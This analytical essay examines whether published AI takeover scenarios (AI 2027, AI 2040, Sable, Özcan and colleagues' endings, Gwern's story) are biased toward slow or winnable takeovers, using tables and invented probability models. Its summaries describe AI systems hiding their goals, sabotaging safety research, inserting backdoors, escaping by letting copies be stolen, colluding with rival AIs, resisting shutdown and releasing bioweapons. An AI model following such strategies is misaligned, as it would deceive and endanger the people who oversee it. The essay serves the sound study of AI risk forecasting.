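In the scenario by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds this unrealistic. He points to the Luddites, who smashed textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, the farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and the Hollywood writers who went on strike over AI in 2023. If AI displaces many people, some will probably organise against it. A scenario writer who includes a revolt may therefore be following history,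 not just adding excitement.

Jedlička thinks Kulveit and colleagues give too little attention to revolt. They do consider it, but think that AI surveillance and policing could stop unrest before it becomes effective. The historical cases show that resistance is likely, but give less reason to expect it to work. Machine-breaking often had only a brief effect, and governments at the time still needed human soldiers to suppress it.

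A faster disaster might also happen before a slow decline is complete. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts gradual disempowerment as a major danger but warns that things could go wrong "earlier, faster and more dramatically".

### Cutting off both ends

A preference for drama could make people neglect both the fastest and the slowest takeovers, because a writer has almost nothing to describe in an instant takeover and the characters have nobody to fight in gradual disempowerment. That would leave visible conflicts that last from days to years. This bias would make experts too confident that a takeover will look like a fight, but it wouldn't necessarily make their estimates of its speed too high or too low on average.

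Suppose an expert should give a 20 percent chance to an instant takeover, 60 percent to a visible struggle and 20 percent to a gradual loss of control. After years of dramatic scenarios, the expert gives them 5, 90 and 5 percent. The expert still considers the instant and gradual takeovers equally likely, but puts their combined chance at 10 percent instead of 40. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why shifting expectations toward faster or slower takeovers might not correct the bias.

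The three hypotheses predict different patterns in published scenarios:

| If stories make takeovers... | Instant takeovers | Visible struggles lasting days to years | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| too slow | rare | common, with real chances to win | common |
| too sudden | common | mostly short, with one dominant AI | rare |
| too dramatic | rare | by far the most common, whether people win or lose | rare |

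Instant takeovers could be rare in stories because storytelling favors slow takeovers or because it favors dramatic ones, but only a preference for drama would make gradual takeovers rare too. Writers' beliefs about AI could also produce either pattern. The format is the more likely cause if the fastest and slowest takeovers appear often in analytical papers, as gradual disempowerment does, but rarely in detailed stories or exercises by people with similar views about AI.

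## The view that slow, contestable scenarios are chosen for good reasons

If most published takeover scenarios are slow and winnable, their writers may have chosen this deliberately. They may expect takeovers to happen that way, or they may want to find out where a policy would fail, which a story can show only if the policy has time to take effect. Such stories can be useful even if they aren't typical, like the engine failures that pilots practise in a simulator.

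### Asking what happens next

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) is the fullest defence of writing AI policy as a story. The project asks anyone who proposes a policy for advanced AI to write a plausible scenario in which the policy makes the world better. At every step, the writer must ask what happens next and whether each actor is following its incentives. The project calls the world "in equilibrium" if every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing.

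If AI can do all knowledge work, for example, a writer who proposes retraining displaced workers has to imagine them moving into manual jobs, and then ask how soon automated researchers will solve robotics. Retraining sounds sensible because people found new jobs after earlier waves of automation. Making AI companies legally liable for harm gives a company no way out of the race if it doesn't trust its own best AI and a Chinese rival is two months behind. The project accepts that liability could still help in other scenarios or as part of a larger package.

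The AI Futures Project found its most useful example while working on what became *AI 2040* (2026), in which the US and China delay superintelligence. The writers wanted the two countries to agree to a pause before either had an AI that could outperform the best human programmers. They then realised that a robust agreement would be much harder if neither side could check that the other was keeping to it, and that much of the technology for checking didn't exist. So they added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it. This also changed what they wanted real governments to do.

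A forecaster would be cheating if they had governments fund verification research because a later chapter needs it, since that need doesn't make the funding more likely. For a planner, the hole in the plot is useful because it shows that a pause depends on work that has to start years earlier.

Testing plans can therefore produce many winnable scenarios without anyone overestimating humanity's chances. Writers testing a plan look for a future in which it works, and the project considers it a big red flag if they can't find one. The project also suggests asking how much they had to change their default picture of the future to make the plan matter.

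Testing whether the world is in equilibrium may also favour slow events. Governments and companies need time to notice what their rivals have done and respond, and hardly any would manage this in a takeover that lasts forty minutes. The project allows actors to ignore their incentives if the writer explains why, so a very fast takeover can pass the test. But a writer who thinks in moves and countermoves will find a slow one much easier to check.

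One reader objected that the test fails when leaders act on ego or whim, and gave Donald Trump's tariffs as an example. The AI Futures Project replied that a plan can reasonably depend on a president behaving irrationally, as long as its writer argues that the president probably will.

The project concedes that scenarios have drawbacks. They take longer to read than a list of principles, and they don't show which parts the writer is sure of. Describing a future concretely may also give writers what the project calls illusory confidence, where they feel surer of that future even though they are still confused about the parts they skipped. Perhaps the biggest risk is anchoring, where people fix on one scenario and plan too little for any other. A detailed future is also easier to imagine, which can make it seem more likely.

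The project's remedy for anchoring is to write many scenarios with different starting points and to prefer policies that would work in most of them. This takes a lot of work, as the project's first big scenario took more than a year.

### How AI 2027 got its pace

The AI Futures Project describes on its website how it wrote that scenario, *AI 2027*. The team started with the period up to mid-2025, then wrote the next period, and so on until it reached an ending. Then it scrapped the draft and did it all again. The team says it wasn't trying to reach any particular ending, and the first one it finished was a takeover that people lose. It then wrote a second branch from roughly the same premises to show a more hopeful outcome as well. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people.

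On this account, the writers did not slow the takeover to give the humans a chance. They could not have paced the first draft toward an ending they didn't yet know, although they had a good idea of the ending by the second draft.

Writing one period at a time creates a different bias, which Eli Lifland, one of the authors, explained in episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast about AI safety research. Suppose something extraordinary has a 3 percent chance of happening each month. A writer who always chooses the most likely next step will never include it, yet the chance of at least one such event in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52 percent. A scenario built only from the most likely steps will therefore be calmer than the future its writer expects. It will also tend to leave out sudden takeovers, which may be unlikely in any given month even if one is likely eventually.

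Lifland said the team tried to avoid this problem but probably should have included more extraordinary events, though each one would have given critics something to attack. A taste for drama doesn't explain this bias, since it would, if anything, have led to more such events.

Lifland said the team also made few changes to the pace because making the takeoff twice as fast or twice as slow would have taken a lot of work. The takeoff forecast that accompanies the story came fairly late, and although it influenced the spacing of some milestones, it mainly explained the team's reasoning. People who study the subject therefore chose the pace as a considered guess, rather than calculating it first and then writing a plot to match.

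The start date stayed fixed in the same way. While the team was writing, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly improves itself, moved from 2027 to 2028. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's single most likely year and because "it would be annoying to change". Other team members expected a later explosion and slower automation. Alexander suggests reading the story as a fast scenario, at about the 80th percentile. This format effect made AI 2027 faster than most of its authors expected, whereas the Sable story was deliberately slowed down.

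Alexander doubted one of the fastest parts of AI 2027. The US took about three years to convert its industry to military production during the Second World War, and AI 2027 supposes that a superintelligence could manage a similar transformation in one. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, he says he is sceptical of this but has only vague reasons, while the forecasters have researched the question. Alexander was responsible for making the story readable and expected a slower transformation, but the team kept the faster pace.

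One slow stretch looks more like a plot device. The AI becomes superintelligent at the end of 2027 but doesn't kill people until 2030. Lifland said it waits to be certain that it can survive without human workers, and that it loses almost nothing by waiting. He also admitted that the authors hadn't thought much about the exact timing. But those years don't make the takeover contestable, because Lifland places the point of no return in late 2027.

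The authors included the hopeful branch, in which people keep control, partly for presentation. Lifland said they worried that a single ending would make them seem more certain than they were, and thought that two would appeal to a wider audience. But they also wanted to know what success would require, and spent some time trying to write an ending in which people slow AI down for long enough to make it safe even if that proves very difficult. When they asked what each actor would do next, they couldn't make the international politics seem realistic, so they published a less hopeful version, in which the delay lasts only a few months and success depends on luck. According to the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo calls this ending a "terrifying path" and not one to aim for.

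### Planning for takeovers that people can stop

*AI 2027* states that its goal is "predictive accuracy", so usefulness for planning can't justify its pace, though it can justify the pace of other groups' scenarios. Smith and colleagues explain that RAND ran its exercise about rogue AI agents to learn how the United States should prepare for and respond to such developments. The scenarios in the British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) are meant for testing policies. They leave out any action by the British government so that officials can add their own and see what difference it makes. For the original 2023 set, the office started with 32 combinations of extreme outcomes and cut them to 13 that seemed coherent. Experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

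The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* also selects scenarios by their usefulness to policymakers. It starts with nine yes-or-no questions about the future, which give 512 combinations, and discards those it judges inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It drops any future in which powerful AI models are freely available and nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy.

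The nine questions don't cover very sudden takeoffs either. The Centre for Future Generations considered asking whether a developer would go from automating half of its AI research to superintelligence in less than a month. It left the question out because it thought such a jump would matter mostly by making misaligned AI more likely, and it already had a question about alignment. The final set does include a takeoff scenario. But for anyone planning a response, a three-week takeoff is very different from a three-year one, even if the AI is equally misaligned in both.

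The case for concentrating on winnable scenarios is that responders have nothing to practise in a crisis they can't affect. They can study winnable scenarios without thinking them likely. A commenter on the launch of AI 2040 called this "playing to our outs". In poker, outs are the cards that could still turn a losing hand into a winning one. A player who is behind should plan for those cards, even if they are unlikely to come up, because no plan will help if they don't.

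Some invented numbers show when this reasoning works. Suppose a government can pay for either response plans or prevention. Response plans would avert 20 percent of slow takeovers and no fast ones. Prevention would avert 5 percent of both. Let *p* be the chance that a takeover, if one comes, is slow. Then:

- share of takeovers averted by response = 0.20*p*
- share of takeovers averted by prevention = 0.05*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*) = 0.05

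Response is better whenever *p* is above 0.25. If *p* is 0.30, fast takeovers are more than twice as likely as slow ones, but response still averts 6 percent of all takeovers, compared with 5 percent for prevention. An official could therefore spend the whole budget on slow takeovers while correctly believing that fast ones are more likely.

But the official does need a value for *p*, and stories might distort it. Suppose the true value is 0.15. Response would avert only 3 percent of takeovers, so prevention is better. If years of slow scenarios have tripled the odds in the official's mind, the official will put *p* at about 0.35, expect response to avert about 7 percent of takeovers, and wrongly choose it over prevention.

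With these numbers, a bias that triples the odds changes the decision only if the true *p* is between 0.10 and 0.25. Below 0.10, even the inflated value is too small to justify choosing response, and above 0.25, response is the better choice even without the bias.

Overestimating how *winnable* slow takeovers are can do just as much damage. If response plans would stop only 10 percent of them, response is better than prevention only when *p* is above 0.50. An official who takes part in exercises that players usually solve could misjudge both *p* and the success rate of response plans, and the errors would multiply.

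The choice also changes if prevention works better against one kind of takeover. If it averts a share *s* of slow takeovers and *f* of fast ones, and *s* is below 0.20, response is better when

*p* > *f* / (0.20 − *s* + *f*)

| Slow takeovers averted by prevention | Fast takeovers averted by prevention | Response is better if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.25 |
| 10% | 5% | 0.33 |
| 5% | 10% | 0.40 |
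| 5% | 1% | 0.06 |

Improving prevention in either case makes it harder to justify choosing response. In the bottom row, prevention hardly works against fast takeovers, perhaps because they are fast precisely when an AI has found a way around the safeguards. Planners should then concentrate on slow takeovers, even if they are rare, because neither policy does much about the fast ones. The planning argument is most convincing here, but it assumes that nobody can find better ways to prevent a fast takeover.

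Lifland thinks planning is a reason to study *fast* takeoffs. He told AXRP that slower ones feel "less pressing because we can do stuff about them later". His median estimate is that AI will take two years to go from fully automating coding to superintelligence, but he gives about a one-in-five chance that it will take ten years or more.

His point can reverse the result of the example. Suppose officials could wait until a slow takeoff was under way and still write response plans that averted 15 percent of slow takeovers. Starting now would then avert only another 5 percent of them, or 0.05*p* of all takeovers, which is less than prevention's 0.05 unless every takeover is slow. Some prevention could probably wait too, which would narrow the gap. Lifland is also talking about the speed of takeoff, which can differ from the speed of takeover. After a fast takeoff, an AI might still need a year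 to take over, and officials who had put off writing their plans would have to write them during the crisis.

### When readers treat a planning scenario as a forecast

Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI risk, recommends judging each strategy against several possible futures, because neither AI experts nor professional forecasters have predicted AI reliably. Ideally, a strategy would work in all of them, but the group accepts that most will work only in some, and that planners will then have to decide which futures are more likely. Planners who choose scenarios for their usefulness therefore still need to estimate probabilities.

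Neither Britain's Government Office for Science nor the Centre for Future Generations estimates how likely its scenarios are. This is more honest than inventing figures, but readers must then get *p* elsewhere, and some will take it from the scenarios themselves. AI progress takes off in only one of the office's five scenarios. A reader who gave all five equal weight would put the chance of that at 20 percent, or at 25 percent if the office had written one fewer slow scenario. The office also hopes that departments will use the set as "a shared baseline", so they could all make this mistake.

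RAND's exercises can be misread in a similar way. RAND describes each of its scenarios as both an acute crisis and "a signpost on a path to a transformative AI future". A crisis is worth practising as long as it is possible and gives officials something to decide, but calling it a signpost suggests that events are likely to go that way. Officials who spend two hours on the crisis may well remember it as a prediction.

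The response to AI 2027 shows how easily readers overlook qualifications. According to Rodriguez and Cox, millions of people have read it, including US Vice President JD Vance. Lifland said that more readers than the team had expected fixed on the year 2027, partly because of the title, and some were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the team's median. In November 2025, the team added a note to the introduction explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and their medians were somewhat later. The team had meant the scenario as a forecast, so readers were right to treat it as one, but they took it to be more exact than it was. Readers could just as easily overlook a note saying that a planning scenario isn't a forecast.

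Readers may not remember the winnable version, though. Axios' *First look* (2026) calls AI 2027 a report "predicting dire outcomes", and Semafor calls it a "gloomy prediction" that humanity won't make it if AI progress continues unchecked. Two summaries are thin evidence, but they suggest that the hopeful branch made less of an impression than the dire one.

AI 2040 is harder to interpret. The AI Futures Project calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction", but also considers it "plausible enough to aim for". Its slow timetable therefore reflects both what its authors want and what they think governments might agree to, and readers can't easily tell how much each contributed. This doesn't matter for judging whether the plan is coherent, but it does for estimating how much time people will have. Readers who want such an estimate would do better to make one from other evidence before reading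 the scenario.

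## What published takeover scenarios depict

If stories favour takeovers of a particular speed or shape, published scenarios should show it. The ten in the table below range from a short story to a policy recommendation. Most give dates, so we can apply the same definitions of takeoff, takeover duration and warning window to each.

The AI Futures Project wrote four of the scenarios. Two are the endings of *AI 2027*, which share a plot until October 2027. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores what might happen if the leading company had close rivals and its AI resisted a shutdown. *AI 2040: Plan A* recommends that governments delay superintelligence by ten years.

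Two more come from *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), which contains the stories behind the Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios, each with two endings. The table includes the only ending in which AI systems clearly seize power and, from a different scenario, an episode in which an AI called Nova escapes.

The table also includes the Sable story, although its authors slowed it down on purpose. The three older accounts are the two halves of Christiano's 2019 essay and Gwern Branwen's 2022 short story, *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*. Branwen wrote it to help readers imagine an extremely fast takeoff that uses only techniques AI researchers already had.

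| Scenario | Takeoff | Takeover duration | Warning window | Open fight? | Could people still win once they knew? | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, race ending, AI Futures Project, 2025 | 9 months | About 4 months; people die 2½ years later | 2 to 3 months | No | Yes, until the end of 2027 | Predict |
| AI 2027, slowdown ending, AI Futures Project, 2025 | 13 months | Attempt fails | Long enough | No | Yes | Show how people might keep control |
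| Competing AIs, AI Futures Project, 2026 | Fast, then paused by treaty | 3 months, ending in a deal | Long enough for a deal | Yes | Partly | Explore a race between rivals |
| Loss of Control, Özcan and colleagues, 2025 | 1 to 2 years | Long secret preparation, then a day of killings | None | Only hopeless resistance | No | Inform policy |
| Nova's escape, Özcan and colleagues, 2025 | Not yet under way | Contained within months | Long enough | No | Yes | Inform policy |
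| Sable, Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Slow until near the end | Long enough for several waves of a pandemic | Only before the escape | No | No | Make the danger understandable |
| AI 2040: Plan A, AI Futures Project, 2026 | About 10 years, by agreement | No takeover | None needed | No | Does not arise | Recommend a plan |
| Gradual failure, Christiano, 2019 | Gradual | No clear start | Many signs, no clear alarm | No | Less and less | Describe likely failures |
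| Sudden breakdown, Christiano, 2019 | Gradual | Slow spread, then collapse | Little | Not necessarily | No | Describe likely failures |
| Gwern Branwen's story, 2022 | Days or less | Days | Almost none | Hardly | No | Help readers imagine a fast takeoff |

Some of these entries are judgement calls. For AI 2027, takeoff runs from March 2027, when AI can do the work of the best programmers, to superintelligence. The takeover starts in September, when an AI first works against its developer. Counting from the first open attack instead would make the takeover much shorter.

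### How people lose in AI 2027

In AI 2027, the leading American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research. By September 2027 it has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human, and runs 300,000 copies of it at about fifty times human speed. Agent-4 does most of what people ask, but it also has the goal of continuing to gain knowledge and influence, so it plans to make its successor loyal to itself instead of to OpenBrain. It doesn't try to escape, because OpenBrain trusts it with more and more of the company's work, including cybersecurity.

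OpenBrain's researchers soon become suspicious of Agent-4. Adding random noise to it improves its performance on some safety research, as if it had been using some of its ability to sabotage the work. Tools that monitor its internal activity also suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover. The evidence is inconclusive, since the tools are known for false alarms. In October, a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*.

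A committee of company and government officials then has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with a Chinese rival only two months behind. In the race ending it votes 6–4 to continue, and humanity does not survive. In the slowdown ending two members switch sides, making the vote 6–4 to slow down, and humanity survives.

After the vote to continue, Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which is loyal to Agent-4. Agent-5 becomes indispensable to politicians and generals by giving them excellent advice. By December, Agent-5 might be able to carry out a coup, but people could probably still unplug it, so it waits. December is probably the last month in which people have any chance of controlling their future.

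Hardly any conflict follows. In 2028, China's leading AI, which is also misaligned, works out what Agent-5 is doing and agrees to cooperate with it against humans. Each AI persuades its own country's military that the other side is building terrifying weapons, and so gets permission to build robot factories. The two AIs then arrange a peace treaty, under which a new system called Consensus-1 replaces them both. People think it will serve the United States and China, but it serves the goals of the two AIs that designed it.

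Most diseases have cures, poverty ends, and people who lose their jobs receive a generous income. People trust the AI more with each week that passes without a betrayal. Then, in mid-2030, Consensus-1 releases biological weapons that silently infect almost everyone. It triggers them with a chemical spray, most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

People can change the outcome only in the first few months, so a reader who remembers only that AI took over between 2027 and 2030 will greatly overestimate how long people had to respond.

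The writers invented a specific strategy for the AI because they thought that simply saying it finds a way to win would lose much of the project's value. They also made Agent-5 a superb but recognisable lobbyist, partly because they doubted that even a superintelligence would have unlimited powers of persuasion, and partly because readers would be sceptical if it did. They think the story probably underestimates AI persuasion. As with Sable, the need to be believable seems to have made the AI weaker than its writers think a real one might be, though here they were also unsure what was possible.

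### Whether more time would have helped

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks people in the race ending should have a better chance of surviving. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he points out that the story's world has far more powerful technology than ours. If both sides had that technology, he thinks, killing everyone with a bioweapon would be "far from the slam-dunk" that the scenario describes. He also argues that individuals need AI that runs on their own devices and is explicitly loyal to them.

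In the online discussion *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo replies that nobody in the race ending learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. He says academics or a small company might eventually produce a trustworthy human-level system, but by then it would be too late, and OpenBrain or its AI might sabotage their work. Lifland adds that, for people in 2028, being able to tell whether an AI is trustworthy may matter more than being able to build a trustworthy one.

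The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether defenders would have a loyal AI, rather than how much time they would have. Suppose a government spends 2028 and 2029 preparing for a pandemic. If its AI is loyal, two years might be enough to develop vaccines and install sensors that detect new viruses. If the AI secretly works for the attacker, the government may spend those years installing sensors that will ignore the virus. People in the race ending also have no reason to start an emergency programme, because everything seems to be going well.

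In the race ending, people get no warning after 2027, and the AI controls every means they have of responding. Adding ten years of prosperity before the attack would make the story much slower, but it wouldn't improve people's chances of winning unless someone used that time to build an AI that people could trust.

### Endings in which people keep control

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain cuts the link that lets half a million copies of Agent-4 share their thoughts, so they have to message each other in English. It also brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question earlier versions of Agent-4 separately. The isolated copies contradict one another because they can't agree on a story. This gives OpenBrain enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down.

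OpenBrain then returns to a design that reasons in ordinary language, so people can read its thoughts. The new system speeds up AI research by a factor of 20 instead of Agent-4's 70, but people can see what is wrong with it, which helps them build a better one. Superintelligence still arrives in April 2028, four months later than in the race ending. A small committee of executives and officials controls it, and China's misaligned AI gets a share of outer space in return for cooperating.

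In his comments on the competing-AIs scenario, Kokotajlo admits that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" in this ending when people decide to shut it down. He thinks a real system in that position would probably find some way to resist, perhaps by escaping. The hopeful ending therefore depends on a highly capable, scheming AI giving up when it has most to lose. Researchers might catch a real AI before it had a backup plan, but this ending is weak evidence that people could win so easily.

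The competing-AIs scenario, written by a researcher named Steven, gives Agent-4 a backup plan. Steven keeps AI 2027's dates because changing too many things at once would make the results harder to interpret. In October 2027, Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself. The US government shuts down the original, but Agent-4 has already allied with China's leading AI. In November, Agent-4 puts its code on public websites and contacts the leaders of dozens of countries, claiming that the US shut it down because it refused to help America dominate the world.

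More than a dozen countries start using the AI. Some put it in charge of aiming missiles and drones, and it secretly gains access to the weapons of others. It also helps terrorists begin making viruses. Even so, the two rogue AIs estimate that they have only a 10 percent chance of taking over. They could gather more resources, but the US has far more computing power and a loyal AI, Elara-3, which will soon overtake them. The AI in the race ending can safely wait, but these two can't, so slower events would help people in this scenario.

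In December, an Iranian drone swarm attacks an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates. The US responds with restraint, and the rogue AIs conclude that they probably can't start a war big enough to win, so they negotiate with Elara-3 instead. The deal leaves Earth to humans and gives the rogue AIs three-quarters of space. At the start of 2028, countries shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power to enforce it.

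Kokotajlo says these events seem "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", though he takes them seriously because similar things often happen in the project's exercises. Steven explains that Elara-3 is loyal partly because he is more optimistic than the rest of the team about making AI safe. His beliefs therefore help explain why people could win here. The need for a good story might have had the same effect, but we don't have to assume it did.

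Nova's escape is much less serious. FrontierAI, a fictional American company, releases Nova in September 2027. When a user tells it to make money quickly by trading cryptocurrency, Nova uses a backdoor it had added to the company's systems months earlier and copies itself to rented servers abroad. The copies make about $140,000, mainly by tricking people into giving up access to their accounts. Investigators at a nonprofit recognise Nova's writing style in several scams, and FrontierAI, the US military and cloud companies quickly shut the copies down.

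Nova's goal is to complete the user's task rather than to rule the world, so its escape is a loss of control well short of a takeover. The escape also gives governments a reason to cooperate, which is the subject of the rest of that scenario. An escape that nobody could stop would have ended the story before governments could negotiate. But a failed escape could easily happen in reality, and people planning international agreements can reasonably ask how governments would respond to one.

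AI 2040 has the slowest takeoff in the table, but its pace is a goal rather than a forecast. The AI Futures Project thinks superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without decisive action by the US and China. Thomas Larsen, one of the project's researchers, told Axios that the plan would spread development over many years, "maybe a decade or so", instead of one year. Even at that pace, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s.

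One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that politicians would accept the project's view of AI by 2028. They also thought the plan should have considered a government takeover of the AI companies, since American politicians have done more drastic things, such as banning alcohol. Both objections concern whether governments would choose to slow AI down, not how fast it would advance otherwise.

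### Quiet takeovers, sudden attacks and gradual decline

In Loss of Control, the ending by Özcan and colleagues, companies automate their AI research and release superintelligent systems by early 2029. By 2030, AI runs whole organisations while their human leaders approve its recommendations. Some people worry that the systems are only pretending to be loyal, but most safety researchers think they have solved that problem.

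In one scenario, bird-sized drones assassinate dozens of political and business leaders around the world on a single day in early 2032. A terrorist group claims responsibility. The new leaders all want to build robots as fast as possible, and people slowly realise that AI systems organised the killings. The systems had different goals and had spent months secretly negotiating with each other. They build a successor called Descendent to pursue a compromise between those goals. Descendent easily crushes human resistance but leaves people comfortable reservations with a combined area about the size of North America.

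This takeover is hard to classify as fast or slow. The visible attack takes a day, but it works only because people have spent years giving AI control of the economy, the armed forces and the internet. A government that expected a slow takeover might wait for signs of trouble, and one that expected an instant takeover might try to stop the drones, but neither would achieve much unless it had acted before 2032 to limit what AI controlled.

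Sable also wins by hiding what it can do. In a passage that AI in Context quotes from the book, Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, but doesn't because this would attract attention. Later it breaks into its developer's computers and replaces a smaller version of itself with one it has designed. It also builds a specialised AI for biomedical research. The story is eventful, but the people in it don't get repeated chances to stop Sable because they don't know what it is doing.

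Branwen's story is the closest to an instant takeover. An AI gets out of control during training and kills everyone within days, far too quickly for any political response. Branwen still describes, in technical detail, what happens between the first mistake and extinction.

Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025) falls between these extremes. In it, an AI conceals its goals, escapes and eventually uses biological weapons. Clymer, an AI safety researcher, presents the story as an account of what could go wrong, not a balanced picture of the future. Like the race ending of AI 2027, it combines a short takeoff with a period of secret preparation.

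Of Christiano's two accounts, only the first, the slow catastrophe, has no attacker. In the second, influence-seeking AI systems fail together, perhaps during a war or another crisis. Christiano describes both in general terms, without named characters or dates. *Gradual Disempowerment* also explains in general terms how people could lose control, and it doesn't follow anyone through the process.

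The Cognitive Revolution, the other takeoff ending by Özcan and colleagues, comes close to a story of gradual decline with specific dates. AI makes people rich and healthy, and governments keep some control, but nobody understands the economy any more. Many people stop taking part in politics. AI systems sometimes use resources for their own interests, such as solving difficult mathematical problems. By 2032, though, people have agreed to slow down and think about what kind of future they want. It is unclear whether they could enforce that decision if the AI systems disagreed.

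### How the three predictions do

The table partly supports the idea that stories make takeovers too dramatic. No takeover in it lasts minutes, and only Branwen's lasts days. Gradual loss of control without an attacker is also rare, and the clearest case is an essay with hardly any plot. If stories simply favoured slow takeovers, we would expect gradual loss of control to be more common.

But drama does not fully explain the pattern, because most scenarios do not contain an open struggle between people and AI. The competing-AIs scenario has one, and the slowdown ending has a political struggle. In the others, the AI usually wins by making people trust it. In the race ending, Loss of Control and Sable, people are beaten before they understand that they have an opponent. None of the three hypotheses predicted so many long but secret takeovers.

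An AI planning a takeover would have good reasons to hide its intentions and be helpful at first. An open attack would be reckless while people can still unplug it, whereas a helpful AI can expect people to give it more power. But betrayal by a trusted adviser is also a very old plot. It lets the writer fill several years with events, and readers can see the danger while the characters can't. We can't tell from the scenarios alone whether writers chose secrecy because it is a sensible strategy or because it makes a good story.

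These scenarios fit the prediction that takeovers would be too slow better than the prediction that they would be too winnable. People can win in the slowdown ending, can stop Nova, and get a partial victory in the competing-AIs scenario. They also have a real chance early in the race ending. But in Loss of Control, Sable and Branwen's story, they have almost no chance once they learn the truth. Many of the takeovers take a long time, but few include a long period of warning.

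A scenario's purpose also helps explain whether people win. It would be strange if they lost in the slowdown ending or AI 2040, but most scenarios meant as warnings or predictions end badly. Someone who read only policy plans could therefore come away much more hopeful than someone who read only warnings, even if the same people wrote both.

### Why counting scenarios doesn't measure belief

Suppose 80 percent of published scenarios are slow. We can't conclude that their writers think 80 percent of possible takeovers would be slow, because some takeovers are easier to write about than others. To correct for this, let *k* be how many times likelier a writer is to publish a scenario about a slow takeover than one about an equally plausible fast takeover. Then:

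underlying odds of slow = published odds of slow / *k*

The published odds of slow to fast takeovers are 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. If a slow scenario is four times as likely to get written as a fast one, *k* is 4 and the underlying odds are 1 to 1. The writers could think fast and slow takeovers are equally likely and still produce four slow stories for every fast one.

| *k* | Underlying share of slow takeovers if 80% of published scenarios are slow |
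|---|---|
| 0.5 | 89% |
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 8 | 33% |

If *k* is less than 1, writers prefer fast takeovers and the published share of slow ones is too low. These numbers are all invented, because nobody has measured *k*. Researchers could estimate it by asking writers how likely they think different takeovers are and comparing the answers with what they publish. Knowing which stories writers abandoned would also help. Yudkowsky and Soares have described one of theirs, but most writers don't publish that information.

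A small sample would be unreliable even if *k* were known exactly. If eight out of ten randomly chosen scenarios were slow, the true share among all published scenarios could plausibly be anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent. Dividing the odds by a *k* of 4 gives an underlying share of between 17 and 91 percent. Most takeovers could be fast, or nearly all could be slow, and the share would still fall within that range.

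These ten scenarios aren't a random sample either. They are well-known or recent works in English, chosen because they seemed useful for comparing different kinds of takeover. Adding the other endings by Özcan and colleagues would fill much of the table with futures in which AI doesn't take over. In those futures, AI progress stalls, a few companies become too powerful, or the US and China fight over Taiwan.

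The scenarios aren't independent of one another, either. Three of them use AI 2027's dates, so they can't count as three separate opinions about the speed of takeoff. In all three, rival AIs settle their differences by designing a joint successor, as they also do in Loss of Control. Several writers may have arrived at this idea by thinking carefully about how AIs would make a deal, or one group's idea may have influenced the others.

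The number of endings is even weaker evidence of probability. AI 2027 has one ending in which people survive and one in which they die, but it doesn't present them as equally likely. In *Catastrophe Through Chaos* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes a disaster in which many confused people make bad decisions under pressure and no single failure is to blame. He calls this his median scenario *for a catastrophe*, not for the future as a whole, and someone could write ten such stories while still thinking that AI will probably turn out well.

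## What analyses without a plot say about speed

Several groups have used equations and data to estimate how fast AI could improve itself. These estimates don't have to hold a reader's interest or give human characters something to do, so they are a useful check on the scenarios. But they cover only takeoff, so for takeover we have to rely on arguments about what could hold an AI back and how it might get around those obstacles.

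### How AI research could feed on itself

If AI can do AI research, better AI means more research, which leads to better AI. On the other hand, researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work. Forecasters describe the balance between these two effects with a number called the returns parameter, *r* (unrelated to the response time *r* used earlier for contestable takeovers):

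*r* = doublings of software efficiency per doubling of cumulative research effort

Software efficiency is how much a developer can get out of a given amount of computing power. Cumulative research effort is all the research done so far. If *r* is 2, doubling that total makes software four times as efficient, but if *r* is 0.5, the total must quadruple for efficiency to double.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research goes twice as fast. But each doubling of efficiency also needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed shows how the time changes:

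time for a doubling / time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

If *r* is above 1, progress speeds up, and if it is below 1, progress slows down. The difference soon becomes enormous, as we can see by supposing that the first doubling takes four months:

| *r* | Each doubling takes | Time for five doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long as the last | 10 years 4 months | 341 years |
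| 1 | As long as the last | 20 months | 40 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long as the last | 11 months | 13 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. In the bottom row, the last five take only two months. If the formula held forever, infinitely many doublings would happen within 14 months, so something the formula leaves out must eventually stop the process.

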